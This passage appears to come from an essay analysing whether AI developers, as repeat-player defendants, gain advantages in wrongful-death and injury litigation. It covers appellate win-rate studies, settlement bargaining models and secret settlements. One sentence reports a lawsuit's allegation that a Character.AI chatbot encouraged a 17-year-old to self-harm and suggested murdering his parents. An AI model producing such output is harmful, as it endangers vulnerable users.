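The remaining four advantages concern rules. Repeat players can lobby for favourable rules, and can choose which cases to settle and which to appeal with future cases in mind. They are also better at telling which rules will make a practical difference, and can better afford to have the favourable ones put into effect. A developer might, for instance, accept a vague order to improve its safeguards because nobody will check whether it complies, and save its effort for fighting a ruling that would expose its internal documents.

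The evidence available to Galanter came mostly from cases unlike the chatbot suits. Craig Wanner's study of 7,900 civil cases in three cities found that businesses and government bodies brought almost six in ten, and that they won more often and settled less often than individual plaintiffs. In such cases the organisation is typically the one suing, often over a debt. Galanter thought that suits by one-shotters against repeat players were uncommon except in personal injury, where contingency fees let people sue without paying a lawyer upfront. Most of the chatbot suits are personal injury cases of this kind.

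### Win rates on appeal

Later researchers tested the theory mainly on appeals, because appeals courts publish their decisions. In *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (1987), Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues studied a random sample of 5,904 cases that 16 state supreme courts decided between 1870 and 1970. They could rarely tell how rich a litigant was, so they sorted the parties into types and assumed, for example, that companies are usually stronger than individuals.

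These courts upheld the lower court's decision about 60 per cent of the time, so raw win rates would have made parties that appealed more often look weaker. Wheeler and colleagues therefore measured "net advantage", which is how often a party wins its own appeals minus how often its opponents win theirs. Companies won 39.1 per cent of their appeals against individuals, and individuals won 37.3 per cent of theirs against companies, giving companies a net advantage of 1.8 percentage points.

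Songer, Sheehan and Haire, in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999), applied the same measure to a random sample of published decisions by the federal courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988. These courts, one level below the US Supreme Court, upheld the ruling under appeal in 72 per cent of the sampled cases. The table gives the presumably stronger party's net advantage, in percentage points, in both studies.

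| Match-up | State supreme courts, 1870–1970 | Federal appeals courts, 1925–1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Business over individual | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| State or local government over individual | 8.4 | 19.5 |
| Federal government over individual | not measured | 34.5 |
| State or local government over business | 6.9 | 21.2 |
| Federal government over business | not measured | 21.9 |

(The state figures leave out small-town governments and one-owner businesses.)

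The litigants with large advantages are all governments. The federal government won 70 per cent of its cases in the appeals courts, twice the rate of individuals. Governments have two benefits that private companies lack. Many of their opponents are convicted criminals with hopeless appeals, and judges often defer to the expertise of federal agencies. Criminal appeals do not explain the whole gap, since the federal government was still 26.7 points ahead of individuals in civil cases. Farole (1999), in *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts*, studied five state supreme courts and also concluded that governments came out ahead, and not necessarily repeat players in general.

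Companies have a small and unstable advantage over individuals. Songer and colleagues found that companies led by 33.6 points in 1937–1945, individuals led by 6.4 points in the 1960s, and companies led again by 8 points from 1970 to 1988. In the state courts, businesses led individuals by 4.3 points in tort cases, the category closest to the chatbot suits. Across all private disputes, the stronger party's lead fell from 6.3 points in the late nineteenth century to 1.8 points after 1940.

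Even on the generous assumption that the full 6.3-point lead carried over to a victim's chance of recovering anything, it would reduce expected liability only modestly. In the earlier example of a $100 million harm, that chance would fall from 50 to about 44 per cent, and the firm's expected payment would fall from $4 million to about $3.5 million. The firm saves far more because nine in ten victims never sue.

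The companies in these samples were also much smaller than a frontier developer. Wheeler and colleagues note that companies from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, appeared very rarely. Songer and colleagues put all businesses in one category. When they checked 50 of the businesses in 1988 cases, only 24 had appeared in the federal appeals courts in the previous five years. If the advantage grows with size, OpenAI or Google has a larger one than these averages show. A little evidence that it does comes from the state courts, where insurance companies led individuals by about 10 points.

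### Defendants on appeal

A developer also has the advantage of usually being the defendant, which does not depend on experience. Wheeler and colleagues point out that many of the benefits Galanter described, such as being able to impose delay and expense, belong to anyone who has money that someone else wants.

Defendants also do better on appeal. Kevin Clermont and Theodore Eisenberg of Cornell examined federal civil trials and appeals since 1988 in *Appeal from Jury or Judge Trial* (2001). Defendants who appealed after losing to a jury got the verdict reversed 31 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for plaintiffs. Clermont and Eisenberg suspected that appeals judges see juries as too generous to plaintiffs and correct for it. They doubted that the mix of cases explained the gap.

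This gap is much wider than the one between companies and individuals, and it is directly relevant to families who sue AI developers. If a family wins a jury verdict in federal court and the company pursues an appeal until the court decides it, the family may have a nearly one in three chance of losing the verdict. But this figure comes from all kinds of civil cases, and wrongful death suits against AI companies may turn out differently.

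### Other countries and newer tests

Results from courts in other countries are mixed. Songer and colleagues report that in the English Court of Appeal, companies had a 14-point advantage over individuals, and governments had a 25-point advantage over companies. In Canada's Supreme Court, big business did nearly as well as the federal government. But in the Philippine Supreme Court, individuals did better than either businesses or the government. Stacia Haynie, who studied that court, suggested that judges in developing societies may favour the weaker side to build their own legitimacy.

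The US Supreme Court is another exception. *Ideology, Status, and The Differential Success of Direct Parties* (Sheehan, Mishler and Songer, 1992) compared ten kinds of litigants there and found that those with greater resources were not consistently more successful. Success depended more on whether the court was liberal or conservative at the time. *Explaining Litigant Success in the High Court of Australia* (Sheehan and Randazzo, 2012) found that one-shotters became more likely to win after *Mabo*, the 1992 decision that recognised Aboriginal title to land. A change in legal doctrine can outweigh the difference between the parties. Whether courts treat chatbots as products could matter more to the plaintiffs suing OpenAI than the size of its legal department.

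*Does Privilege Prevail?* (Haynie, Randazzo and Sheehan, 2024) extends the comparison to more than 15,000 decisions from the high courts of Australia, Canada, India, the Philippines, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Other recent work looks at lawyers. *Do Better Lawyers Win More Often?* (Chesterman, 2020) found that larger and better-resourced law firms tend to do better in Singapore's Supreme Court. Bloomberg Government's *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All* describes a study by Mitu Gulati and co-authors of the 4,599 lawyers who argued for private parties in the US Supreme Court between 1970 and 2023. More experienced lawyers won more often, but not much more often than lawyers with only some experience.

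That last result is mildly encouraging for plaintiffs, since a family can hire a lawyer with some experience. Wheeler and colleagues found something similar when the gap between the parties was moderate. Weaker parties won 29.1 per cent of their appeals when they had a solo lawyer against a law firm, and 47.8 per cent when they had a law firm against a solo lawyer. When the gap was widest, having the law firm made almost no difference (25.0 against 27.8 per cent). A family suing a frontier developer is in the widest category, but those two figures come from only 46 cases, so they are weak evidence that good lawyers cannot help.

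### Why a 50 per cent win rate can hide a large advantage

All of these studies count cases fought to a decision, which are not a random sample of disputes. This selection effect can completely hide an advantage.

Suppose two companies each face 100 claims over similar injuries, but one has better lawyers, better records and more favourable contracts, which turn many strong claims against it into weak ones. Both sides in each dispute know roughly how strong the claim is. They settle the clear cases, because neither side wants to pay for a trial whose result it can predict, and go to trial only when the outcome is uncertain.

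| | Ordinary defendant | Powerful defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Weak claims (10 per cent chance of winning) | 20 | 60 |
| Toss-ups (50 per cent) | 20 | 20 |
| Strong claims (90 per cent) | 60 | 20 |
| Expected plaintiff wins if all 100 went to trial | 66 | 34 |
| Expected plaintiff wins in the 20 actual trials | 10 | 10 |
| Win rate a researcher would see | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

The powerful company has cut the value of the claims against it almost in half. If each claim is for $1 million and settles for its expected value, the company pays $34 million instead of $66 million. Yet plaintiffs win half of their trials against each company, so a researcher who looked only at verdicts would conclude that power makes no difference.

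Win rates can mislead in the other direction too. If the powerful company settles only the 20 strong claims and takes the other 80 to trial, plaintiffs win 6 of the 60 weak cases and 10 of the 20 toss-ups, or 20 per cent overall. The company looks much stronger than before, but only its choice of which cases to settle has changed.

In its simplest form, the model George Priest and Benjamin Klein published in 1984 predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, regardless of the legal standard or who the parties are. The prediction depends on both sides having the same amount at stake, but a developer worried about many future cases has more at stake than a family suing it. Real win rates often differ from 50 per cent. Doctors and hospitals, for example, win most malpractice trials.

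Win rates also depend on who chooses to sue. Eisenberg and the economist Henry Farber studied more than 200,000 federal civil suits in *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997). They found that cases brought by individuals were more likely to reach trial than cases brought by companies, and less likely to succeed. They attributed this to individuals varying more than companies in their willingness to litigate. Some individuals will pursue a weak case because they are angry or want to be heard, while a company usually drops a claim that is not worth the cost. On this account, individuals could lose more often even in a court that treats everyone alike.

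Appeals add further selection effects. Only some losers appeal, some appeals settle, and Songer and colleagues' data exclude unpublished decisions. It can also be hard to tell which side has the advantage. If jurors sympathise with bereaved families and sometimes find against a company on thin evidence, the company will have good grounds to appeal and will win more of its appeals, giving it a positive net advantage on appeal even though it did worse than it should have at trial.

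Appellate studies are good evidence about what happens to the cases that appeals courts decide, and those decisions matter because they bind lower courts. But the studies provide little evidence about who wins trials and almost none about who does well in settlements, where most of the money changes hands.

### Is it experience or money?

Richard Lempert, a law professor at Michigan, reviewed 25 years of this research in *A Classic at 25* (1999) and thought that nobody had yet shown that repeat playing matters in itself. Repeat players in the data are nearly always richer and more powerful than their opponents, and those that are governments also have a special standing with judges. To isolate the effect of experience, a researcher would have to compare powerful parties that litigate often with equally powerful parties that seldom do, and almost nobody had done so. One study of Russian businesses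 came close and found no consistent effect, but it looked at how they managed disputes, not whether they won in court.

Criminal courts seem to offer a counterexample. Repeat defendants do worse than first-time defendants, partly because prosecutors can use their criminal records against them.

Songer and colleagues offered some evidence that experience matters separately from wealth. In their statistical model, which controlled for the judges' politics and for criminal cases, the strength of the party that appealed made more difference than the strength of its opponent. They reasoned that money should help both sides equally, but only the party that lost the first round chooses whether to appeal, and experienced litigants make that choice better.

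Lempert replied that governments accounted for most of this result, and that government lawyers may simply have more reason to be selective about appeals. Private lawyers earn a fee from an appeal even if it fails, while government lawyers earn the same salary whether or not they appeal and have too many cases to appeal them all, so they drop the weak ones. This objection seems fair. The gap between businesses and individuals as appellants, which is the comparison that matters for AI developers, was small, at 30.8 against 26.1 per cent.

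In Galanter's defence, his original definition of a repeat player already included the resources to pursue long-run interests, so evidence that experience is useless without money does not contradict it. The study of securities arbitration by Egan, Matvos and Seru, published long after Lempert wrote, also comes closer to isolating experience, because the firms' advantage seems to have come more from knowledge than from money. It is still not a clean test, because a rich newcomer could hire someone with the same knowledge, and parties to a lawsuit cannot choose their judge as those firms chose arbitrators.

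Lempert also doubted whether the "haves" come out ahead in court at all. No one can tell without knowing how much defendants should have paid, which no one knows. Malpractice defendants win most of their trials but also pay large sums in settlements. Injured people as a group clearly gain from tort law compared with where they stood before suing, because under contingency fees they risk little and sometimes recover a great deal. Lempert still guessed that the "haves" do better in court, but thought they gain more from influencing legislation than from clever litigation.

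If experience is what helps litigants win, a family suing an AI developer can get that experience by hiring a law firm that has sued AI companies before. If money matters, the firm must also be able to keep paying for experts and depositions throughout a long case.

### Musk v. OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI faced a well-funded and well-represented plaintiff, Elon Musk, the world's richest man. Musk had helped found OpenAI and had put $38 million into it in its early years. He accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and another executive, Greg Brockman, of betraying a promise to keep it a nonprofit. He wanted Altman off the board. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that he also sought $150 billion in damages, which would have gone to OpenAI's charitable arm.

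Musk got much further than most plaintiffs. The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks, and Altman, Brockman and Microsoft's chief executive testified. Brockman revealed that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. On 18 May, the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued after the legal deadline for his claims. The jury was advisory, but the judge adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims, as OPB reported.

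Musk has fared no better in other cases. In June, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit by his company xAI accusing OpenAI of inducing an engineer to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). He also lost as a defendant in a case where Twitter shareholders accused him of fraud, and he is appealing (Law360, *Musk Wants 9th Circ. To Weigh Twitter Investor Trial Loss*).

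The OpenAI verdict is poor evidence that wealth does not help against a frontier developer. Musk and OpenAI are both rich, so the case did not match a strong party against a weak one. The jury decided a question about dates, so the verdict does not show whether an equally wealthy plaintiff with a timely claim would have won. Plaintiffs without Musk's resources also lose on procedure. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*, a group of anonymous programmers lost an appeal because they had not told the court clearly enough that they wanted to pursue a theory about AI inputs.

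Galanter's theory is also about averages, so it is consistent with rich litigants losing many cases. In Wheeler and colleagues' sample, stronger parties lost 58 per cent of the appeals they brought against weaker ones.

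## Why most cases settle, and what settlement hides

Studies of win rates leave out settlements, in which the defendant pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the claim. A trial costs both sides money, so both can usually gain by settling. Economists work out when they will settle by comparing the least the plaintiff would accept with the most the defendant would pay.

Take a family suing a developer for $5 million. Both sides think the family has a 40 per cent chance of winning. A trial would cost the family's side $0.5 million and the developer $1.5 million. (All the sums in these examples are invented.) The family should accept anything above what it expects from a trial:

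0.4 × $5 million − $0.5 million = $1.5 million

The developer should pay anything below what a trial would cost it on average:

0.4 × $5 million + $1.5 million = $3.5 million

Any sum from $1.5 million to $3.5 million therefore suits both sides. The range is $2 million wide, equal to their combined trial costs. If they settle at the midpoint, the developer pays $2.5 million.

On this account, the simplest explanation for a trial is that the two sides disagree about the odds. If the family puts its chance of winning at 65 per cent and the developer puts it at 20 per cent, the family wants at least $2.75 million and the developer will pay at most $2.5 million, so they can't agree on a settlement. The family's estimate has to be more than 40 percentage points above the developer's to rule out a deal, because the two sides' combined costs of $2 million are 40 per cent of the $5 million at stake.

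Priest and Klein argue in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that disagreements that large are more likely in close cases. In their model, each side estimates, with some error, how far the defendant's conduct was from the legal standard. Klerman and Lee illustrate the effect in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025). If the plaintiff's estimate falls exactly on the standard, the plaintiff sees a 50 per cent chance of winning. A defendant whose estimate is one standard error more favourable to itself puts the plaintiff's chance at 16 per cent. If both estimates are instead well to one side of the standard, the same gap between them changes the plaintiff's perceived chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points. That is why only the toss-ups went to trial in the earlier example of two companies facing 100 claims each.

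### A developer with other cases pending

The developer in this example cares only about one case, but a real one may have dozens. Suppose that losing this trial would raise the expected cost of its other pending suits by $10 million, that winning would lower it by $5 million, and that a settlement would leave it unchanged. The most the developer would pay is now

0.4 × ($5 million + $10 million) − 0.6 × $5 million + $1.5 million = $4.5 million.

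The family's minimum is still $1.5 million, so the two sides settle, probably for more than before. Splitting the difference now gives $3 million. The family gets an extra half a million dollars because of lawsuits it has nothing to do with.

If the family has only a 10 per cent chance of winning, the result is very different:

0.1 × ($5 million + $10 million) − 0.9 × $5 million + $1.5 million = −$1.5 million

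A negative maximum means that the developer would want $1.5 million from the family before it gave up the trial. It wants the verdict.

| Family's chance of winning | Family's minimum | Developer's maximum, this case only | Developer's maximum, counting other cases | Result when other cases count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $0 | $2 million | −$1.5 million | Trial, unless the family gives up |
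| 15 per cent | $0.25 million | $2.25 million | −$0.5 million | Trial |
| 40 per cent | $1.5 million | $3.5 million | $4.5 million | Settlement |
| 70 per cent | $3 million | $5 million | $10.5 million | Settlement |

The developer settles when the family's chance of winning is above 20 per cent and fights when it is lower. In the 70 per cent case, it would pay more than twice the family's whole claim to avoid a trial. At 10 per cent, the family's side only breaks even by going to trial, so a family with a weaker claim would do better to drop it. A developer in this position settles its weak cases and tries its strong ones, so anyone who judges its record by its verdicts will think better of it than they should.

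Losing a case might matter more to a developer than winning one, partly because of how American law treats earlier findings. In *Parklane Hosiery v. Shore* (1979), the Supreme Court gave federal trial judges discretion to let a new plaintiff rely on a finding made against the defendant in an earlier case. But a developer that beats one plaintiff cannot use that win to bind another who took no part in the case.

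*The Role of Precedents in Repeated Litigation* (Che and Yi, 1991) develops this argument more fully. It considers a defendant who faces a series of plaintiffs in courts that follow their own earlier decisions. *Trial Incentives in Sequential Litigation* (Bernhardt and Lee, 2014) describes the result as giving the defendant a reason to go to trial to set a precedent, which can turn a nuisance claim into a favourable one. The claim's weakness makes it worth fighting, even if it would have been cheap to settle.

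Bernhardt and Lee add that a verdict can discourage later plaintiffs even if it sets no precedent, because they use it to judge their own chances. Suppose again that every plaintiff starts with a 40 per cent chance of winning, and that the cases resemble each other fairly closely (a correlation of 0.5 in their model). The next plaintiff's chance rises to 70 per cent if the first wins and falls to 20 per cent if the first loses. A lawyer who must spend $500,000 on a $5 million case for a one-third fee can expect a fee of $667,000 at 40 per cent but only $333,000 at 20 per cent, which is less than the outlay, and would turn the case down. One defence verdict could keep a group of similar claims out of court.

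Investors also consider whether a trial win will deter later suits. When Intuitive Surgical won a negligence trial in 2013, an analyst remarked that the victory could deter further suits and lead some cases to settle quickly. But Bernhardt and Lee describe the conditions for going to trial to deter later suits as demanding. A defence win has to discourage later plaintiffs, a settlement alone must not be enough to discourage them, and the savings have to exceed both sides' trial costs. If the later claims were for $10 million each, the lawyer's expected fee at 20 per cent would again be $667,000, and the suits would keep coming. Wrongful death claims against a frontier developer may well follow this pattern.

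### What the developer knows and the family doesn't

A case can also go to trial because one side has better information. Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, showed how this can keep the case from settling even though a settlement would save both sides money.

Suppose the developer's internal documents are either damaging, which gives the family a 65 per cent chance of winning, or fairly clean, which gives it a 15 per cent chance. The developer knows which, but the family thinks the two are equally likely, so it puts its overall chance at 40 per cent, as before. Leaving other cases aside, a developer with damaging documents would pay up to $4.75 million to settle, and one with clean documents up to $2.25 million.

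The family can demand $2.25 million, which the developer would accept whether or not its documents are damaging. If the family demands $4.75 million instead, the developer pays only if its documents are damaging, which they are half the time. Otherwise the developer refuses, and the family goes to a trial where it can expect $0.25 million after costs. The larger demand brings in $2.5 million on average, so the family makes it. Half of these disputes then go to trial, and families win 15 per cent of the trials. If every dispute had gone to trial, they would have won 40 per cent.

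The developer here has no interest in precedent, yet the same pattern appears, and the damaging documents stay out of court. In real disputes, the family also knows things the developer doesn't, such as what else was going wrong in a son's life. Klerman and Lee report that when neither side is fully informed, some models again predict that the close cases go to trial.

The best evidence on which cases go to trial comes from medicine. David Studdert and Michelle Mello had experts review the files of malpractice claims, including settled ones. Ten per cent of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, compared with 23 per cent of those without one. Doctors and their insurers seem to mostly settle when they are in the wrong. Doctors win most trials, but Klerman and Lee point out that it is hard to say whether this is because they have more at stake than the patient or because they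 know more about what happened. A study of unequal stakes found only a weak effect, with plaintiffs winning 3.8 per cent less often when the defendant had more to lose.

So the table above probably exaggerates how neatly a developer can sort its cases. A general counsel does not know whether a claim has a 15 or 25 per cent chance of success, and no one can put a monetary value on a verdict's effect on future suits. The direction of the bias seems much more certain than its size.

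### How many cases settle, and how early

Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and say that it is often 20 per cent or lower in other countries. Lawyers often cite a figure of 95 per cent, which is too high. That figure may come partly from confusing cases that settle with cases that never reach trial, which include many that judges dismiss or plaintiffs abandon.

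Injury cases settle more often than most. Theodore Eisenberg and Charlotte Lanvers found that 63.8 per cent of tort cases settled in one federal court and 87.2 per cent in another. *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City* (2017) used the closing statements that lawyers there file after each contingency-fee case. According to WorkCompCentral's account of the results, about 84 per cent of cases settled, clients abandoned 13 per cent, and a trial or other ruling decided less than 2 per cent. The study's researchers thought that Eisenberg and Lanvers had counted some abandoned cases as settlements. Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker stress in *Settlement as Construct* (2024) that the settlement rate depends heavily on how researchers classify cases. A court's record may show only that the plaintiff withdrew the suit, not whether anyone paid.

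Settlements also tend to come early, at least in job discrimination suits, where an individual usually faces a company. Eisenberg describes a study of 1,672 such cases in federal courts between 1988 and 2003. Judges dismissed 19 per cent, and half settled early. Of the 522 plaintiffs who continued, 293 lost on summary judgment, 129 settled late, and 100 went to trial, where 32 won. Roughly seven in ten of these 522 plaintiffs therefore got nothing.

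Some of them probably never had a decent early offer, because the employer thought their claims were weak, so we can't conclude that each of them should have taken one. But a lawyer who has seen numbers like these will pass them on to a client who is wondering whether to hold out.

Contingency fees add a pressure of their own. The $1.5 million minimum in the first example treats the family and its lawyer as one person. Suppose instead that the lawyer pays the $0.5 million cost of the trial and takes a third of any recovery. From a trial, the lawyer expects

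1/3 × 0.4 × $5 million − $0.5 million ≈ $167,000,

which is also the fee on a settlement of $0.5 million. The family pays none of the trial costs, so on average it does better at trial unless the offer is above $2 million. Between $0.5 million and $2 million, the lawyer gains from accepting and the family loses. The decision belongs to the client, but few clients will know enough to overrule their lawyer. A family that dislikes risk, or has bills to pay, may accept less than $2 million anyway.

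The New York data suggest that plaintiffs do not, on average, give up much by settling. In another study, Eric Helland, Klerman and Lee compared settlements with the expected value of a trial, which is the average award multiplied by the chance of winning, and found them almost identical. That is reassuring about ordinary injury claims, and it also means that the settled and tried cases there differed less than most theories predict. It is weaker evidence about a suit against an AI company, where neither side has many past awards to go by. Still, there is no good reason to assume that a developer pays much less by settling than it could expect to pay after a trial.

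### The price of silence

Many settlements require secrecy about the amount, the evidence or the whole dispute. Vanderbilt economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum have studied who loses from this secrecy. *Hush money* (1999) describes two families who sued Xerox over pollution from a plant in New York State, where a girl had developed a rare cancer. Xerox settled in 1988 without admitting liability, paying about $4.75 million and relocating the families. The judge sealed the court records and barred the families and their lawyers from discussing the matter publicly.

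In their model, another victim may exist who does not yet realise that the defendant could be responsible. A trial is certain to alert that person, an open settlement might, and a confidential one is less likely to. Put numbers on it. A later suit would cost the developer $4 million, and the later victim has a 50 per cent chance of finding out after an open settlement but only 20 per cent after a confidential one. Silence is then worth

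(0.5 − 0.2) × $4 million = $1.2 million

to the developer. If the first family gets half of that, it is $600,000 better off and so is the developer. Nothing about the later victim's injury has changed, but the chance of making a claim for it has fallen by more than half. The first family's bonus comes, in effect, out of the later victim's pocket.

Daughety and Reinganum found that early plaintiffs always prefer to have the option of secrecy, while later plaintiffs are better off without it. Whether the average plaintiff gains from the option depends on the details, partly because the 1999 model assumes that the defendant's fault in one case implies nothing about its fault in the next. For example, Xerox might have caused one illness and not another.

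Their follow-up article, *Informational externalities in settlement bargaining* (2002), assumes that the defendant is equally at fault in both cases. Under that assumption the average plaintiff loses out, even though the model favours plaintiffs by letting them make take-it-or-leave-it demands. Chatbot suits seem closer to this version, at least where several families challenge the same design choice, although each family still has to prove that the design caused its own loss.

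A court once came close to putting a price on secrecy. The oil company Conoco was on trial over claims by 178 residents of two North Carolina trailer parks that petrol had leaked into their drinking water. It settled partway through, and the judge sealed the agreement. A court clerk then gave a copy to a reporter by mistake, and the local newspaper published the main terms. The judge held the paper in contempt and set a civil penalty to reflect what the publicity would probably cost Conoco in future suits, of which it already faced more than fifty. (An appeals court later reversed the contempt findings on procedural grounds.)

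Secrecy may also make products less safe. In *Secrecy and Safety* (2005), Daughety and Reinganum model a firm that learns how dangerous its product is from customers' complaints, then decides whether to pay for a new design. Confidential settlements keep victims from sharing evidence, so fewer of them can prove a claim, and new customers cannot look up the firm's record. The firm keeps designs it would have replaced if its settlements were public, and average safety falls.

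In the earlier example of a $100 million harm, if secrecy cut the share of victims who sue from one in ten to one in twenty, the AI developer's expected liability would fall from $4 million to $2 million, not counting whatever it paid for silence. The $10 million safeguard would then reduce that liability by $1 million instead of $2 million.

Secrecy can also hurt a firm, because customers who know that it settles in secret may suspect the worst and buy less. Daughety and Reinganum show that a firm can prefer openness if it can prove its good record cheaply enough. Evidence from real products is disputed. In 1995 the legal scholar David Luban listed silicone breast implants, pickup trucks and heart valves among the products whose defects secrecy allegedly hid. Arthur Miller, a law professor at Harvard, had argued in 1991 that in many of these cases sealed settlements had not caused further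 harm.

### The Character.AI and Google settlements

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle five suits by families in four states. Besides Garcia's case in Florida, JURIST lists suits in Colorado, New York and Texas. In one of the five, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the agreement was still only "in principle". The companies disclosed no terms and admitted no liability in the filings, and neither Character Technologies nor the families' lawyers would comment.

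Both companies had reasons to worry about more than these five families. Character Technologies had millions of other users, and Google supplies models and cloud computing to many other firms. If Garcia had won against Google as a component maker and an appeals court had upheld the verdict, every developer that helps a customer build an app would have had to consider its own liability. The settlement fits the theory that repeat players pay to settle cases that could set a bad precedent for them.

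But it fits other explanations just as well. The companies may have wanted to save legal fees, keep their executives from testifying in public, or avoid weeks of news coverage about dead children. The settlement amounts would help distinguish these explanations. In the example with a 40 per cent chance, a developer thinking only of the case in front of it would never pay more than $3.5 million, so a higher payment would suggest that it feared the effect on other suits or on its reputation. The amounts are secret, so outsiders cannot make even that rough inference.

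Secret settlements also limit what the next family can learn. Garcia's complaint and the judge's 2025 ruling were public and widely reported, so secrecy is unlikely to keep other victims from finding out that they have a claim. But it can keep a family suing OpenAI from finding out how much earlier families accepted. A company that has settled several such suits knows those amounts, while a family's lawyer knows them only if the same firm handled the earlier cases, and even then may not be free to share them. By contrast, the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is public, because a judge has to approve the settlement of a class action.

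The larger loss from settlement is the rulings that courts never make. Because the suit over Sewell Setzer's death settled, no jury decided whether a chatbot contributed to it, and no appeals court reviewed what the trial judge had said about free speech, product liability or Google's role. OpenAI is now contesting the free speech and product liability points in other courts. Some companies do let such questions reach a jury. Meta and YouTube went to trial over social media and lost, after Snap and TikTok had settled shortly before the trial.

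It is also hard to credit the January 2026 settlement with making the app safer, because Character Technologies had already announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats and introduce a new age-verification system. The pending lawsuits may have influenced that decision, but so may the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into chatbots and children. No one outside the agreement can check whether it includes a promise to keep the ban.

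### What families gain from settling

The families may still have been right to settle, because settling ended the uncertainty. A trial and an appeal could have taken years more, and the appeal might have overturned a verdict in their favour.

Settlement also spares a family a lot of exposure. To contest causation, a company's lawyers would have gone through a dead teenager's messages, medical records and relationship with his parents, and then questioned the parents about them in front of a jury. Miller defended confidential settlements partly on privacy grounds. *The Case Against Secret Settlements*, which argues the opposite, quotes him as saying that litigants "do not give up their privacy rights" by going to court.

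Not all plaintiffs want privacy, though. Bachar (2025) asked two representative samples of 500 Americans to imagine being plaintiffs, one group in a product dispute and the other in a sexual harassment case. Respondents were more willing to accept a public settlement than a confidential one, and less willing to settle with a repeat wrongdoer than with a first-time one. The amount of money mattered in both disputes. Turning down a real offer is much harder than answering a survey, so a company that pays enough extra can probably still buy the silence of many people who would rather speak.

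Some states have tried to remove that choice. California's STAND Act, which restricts secret settlements of sexual misconduct claims, has inspired similar laws in more than a dozen states. Critics of these laws, as Engstrom and colleagues (2025) summarise them, argue that defendants will offer less if they cannot buy silence, and that some victims will then not come forward. The hush money model supports the claim about lower offers. In that example, a ban on secrecy would cost the first family $600,000, and it would be strange to make a bereaved parent pay for other people's information without even considering compensation. But the ban would also restore the later victim's chance of making a claim.

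Precedent raises a similar conflict. *Precedent Lost* describes the view that courts exist to resolve disputes and that new law is a by-product the parties have no duty to produce. Judges can hardly force a family to keep suing for other people's benefit.

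## How developers and their critics shape the rules

A family that settles its lawsuit against an AI developer has little reason to care how the law develops afterwards. The developer has a reason to spend money on getting a favourable rule from the courts, because the same rule will apply when the next family sues. It can choose which disputes reach a judge, and it can ask legislators to change the rule.

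### Which cases become law

The best-known study of how settlement skews the law is Catherine Albiston's *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999), which analysed the court opinions that interpreted the Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993. The act lets workers at companies with fifty or more employees take up to twelve weeks of unpaid leave, for example after a birth or during a serious illness. Employers tended to settle the cases they were likely to lose and litigate the ones they were likely to win. Workers who succeeded often did so privately, so their experiences did not inform how judges interpreted the act. Albiston called this the paradox of losing by winning, and suggested that the early opinions could then influence later ones.

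Court procedure adds to the effect. Dismissing a worker's claim ends the case, so the worker can appeal, and an appeals court may turn the defeat into binding law. If the judge lets the claim continue, the employer usually has to wait to appeal and often settles first. The same rule spared Megan Garcia an early appeal, but it also prevented an appeals court from making the ruling in her favour binding on others.

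The job discrimination suits that Eisenberg described give an idea of how lopsided the record can become. More than half of those plaintiffs settled, and most of them presumably got something, yet employers won about 95 per cent of the cases that a court decided. (The comparison leaves out rulings that merely let a case continue, and lawyers do cite those, as they cite Garcia's.)

A law can still work when its record of precedents is skewed. Webber, in *Families Are More Popular Than Feminism*, reports that workers who later sued under the leave act were nearly twice as likely to win as discrimination plaintiffs, and won roughly 60 per cent of their trials. Webber thinks judges see leave as a neutral benefit and find it less controversial than a discrimination claim. The figures suggest that a statute's wording and politics can matter more than employers' choices about which cases to fight.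 They do not refute Albiston, since leave plaintiffs might have done even better with a fuller set of precedents.

AI developers can choose their cases in the same way. Settling can also preserve a ruling the company likes. Anthropic's settlement with authors, for example, left in place a decision that training on lawfully bought books was fair use.

Avraham and Rosen-Zvi (2025), in *The Problem of Biased Precedents*, propose that an outsider who wants a ruling should insure the plaintiff. In one version, an advocacy group or a state body guarantees the settlement offer, so that the plaintiff can turn it down safely. Take the earlier family with a 40 per cent chance of winning $5 million and an offer of $3 million. If the group promises to pay the $3 million should the family lose, the guarantee costs it

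0.6 × $3 million = $1.8 million

on average, before the costs of the trial. The developer in that example would have gone up to $4.5 million, and matching that offer would cost $2.7 million. A verdict sets no precedent either, so the guarantee would have to last through an appeal. A large foundation could afford this once or twice. It would be a strange use of money for a group like Tech Justice Law, which could file many new complaints for the same sum.

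### Erasing a ruling

A company that has lost a case can try to have the ruling vacated, or cancelled by a court. Suppose the family has won its $5 million and the verdict has raised the expected cost of the developer's other suits by $10 million, partly because later plaintiffs may be able to rely on the jury's findings. If vacating the verdict would undo all of that, the developer would pay up to $15 million for a settlement that included vacating it, and the family would gain from anything above $5 million.

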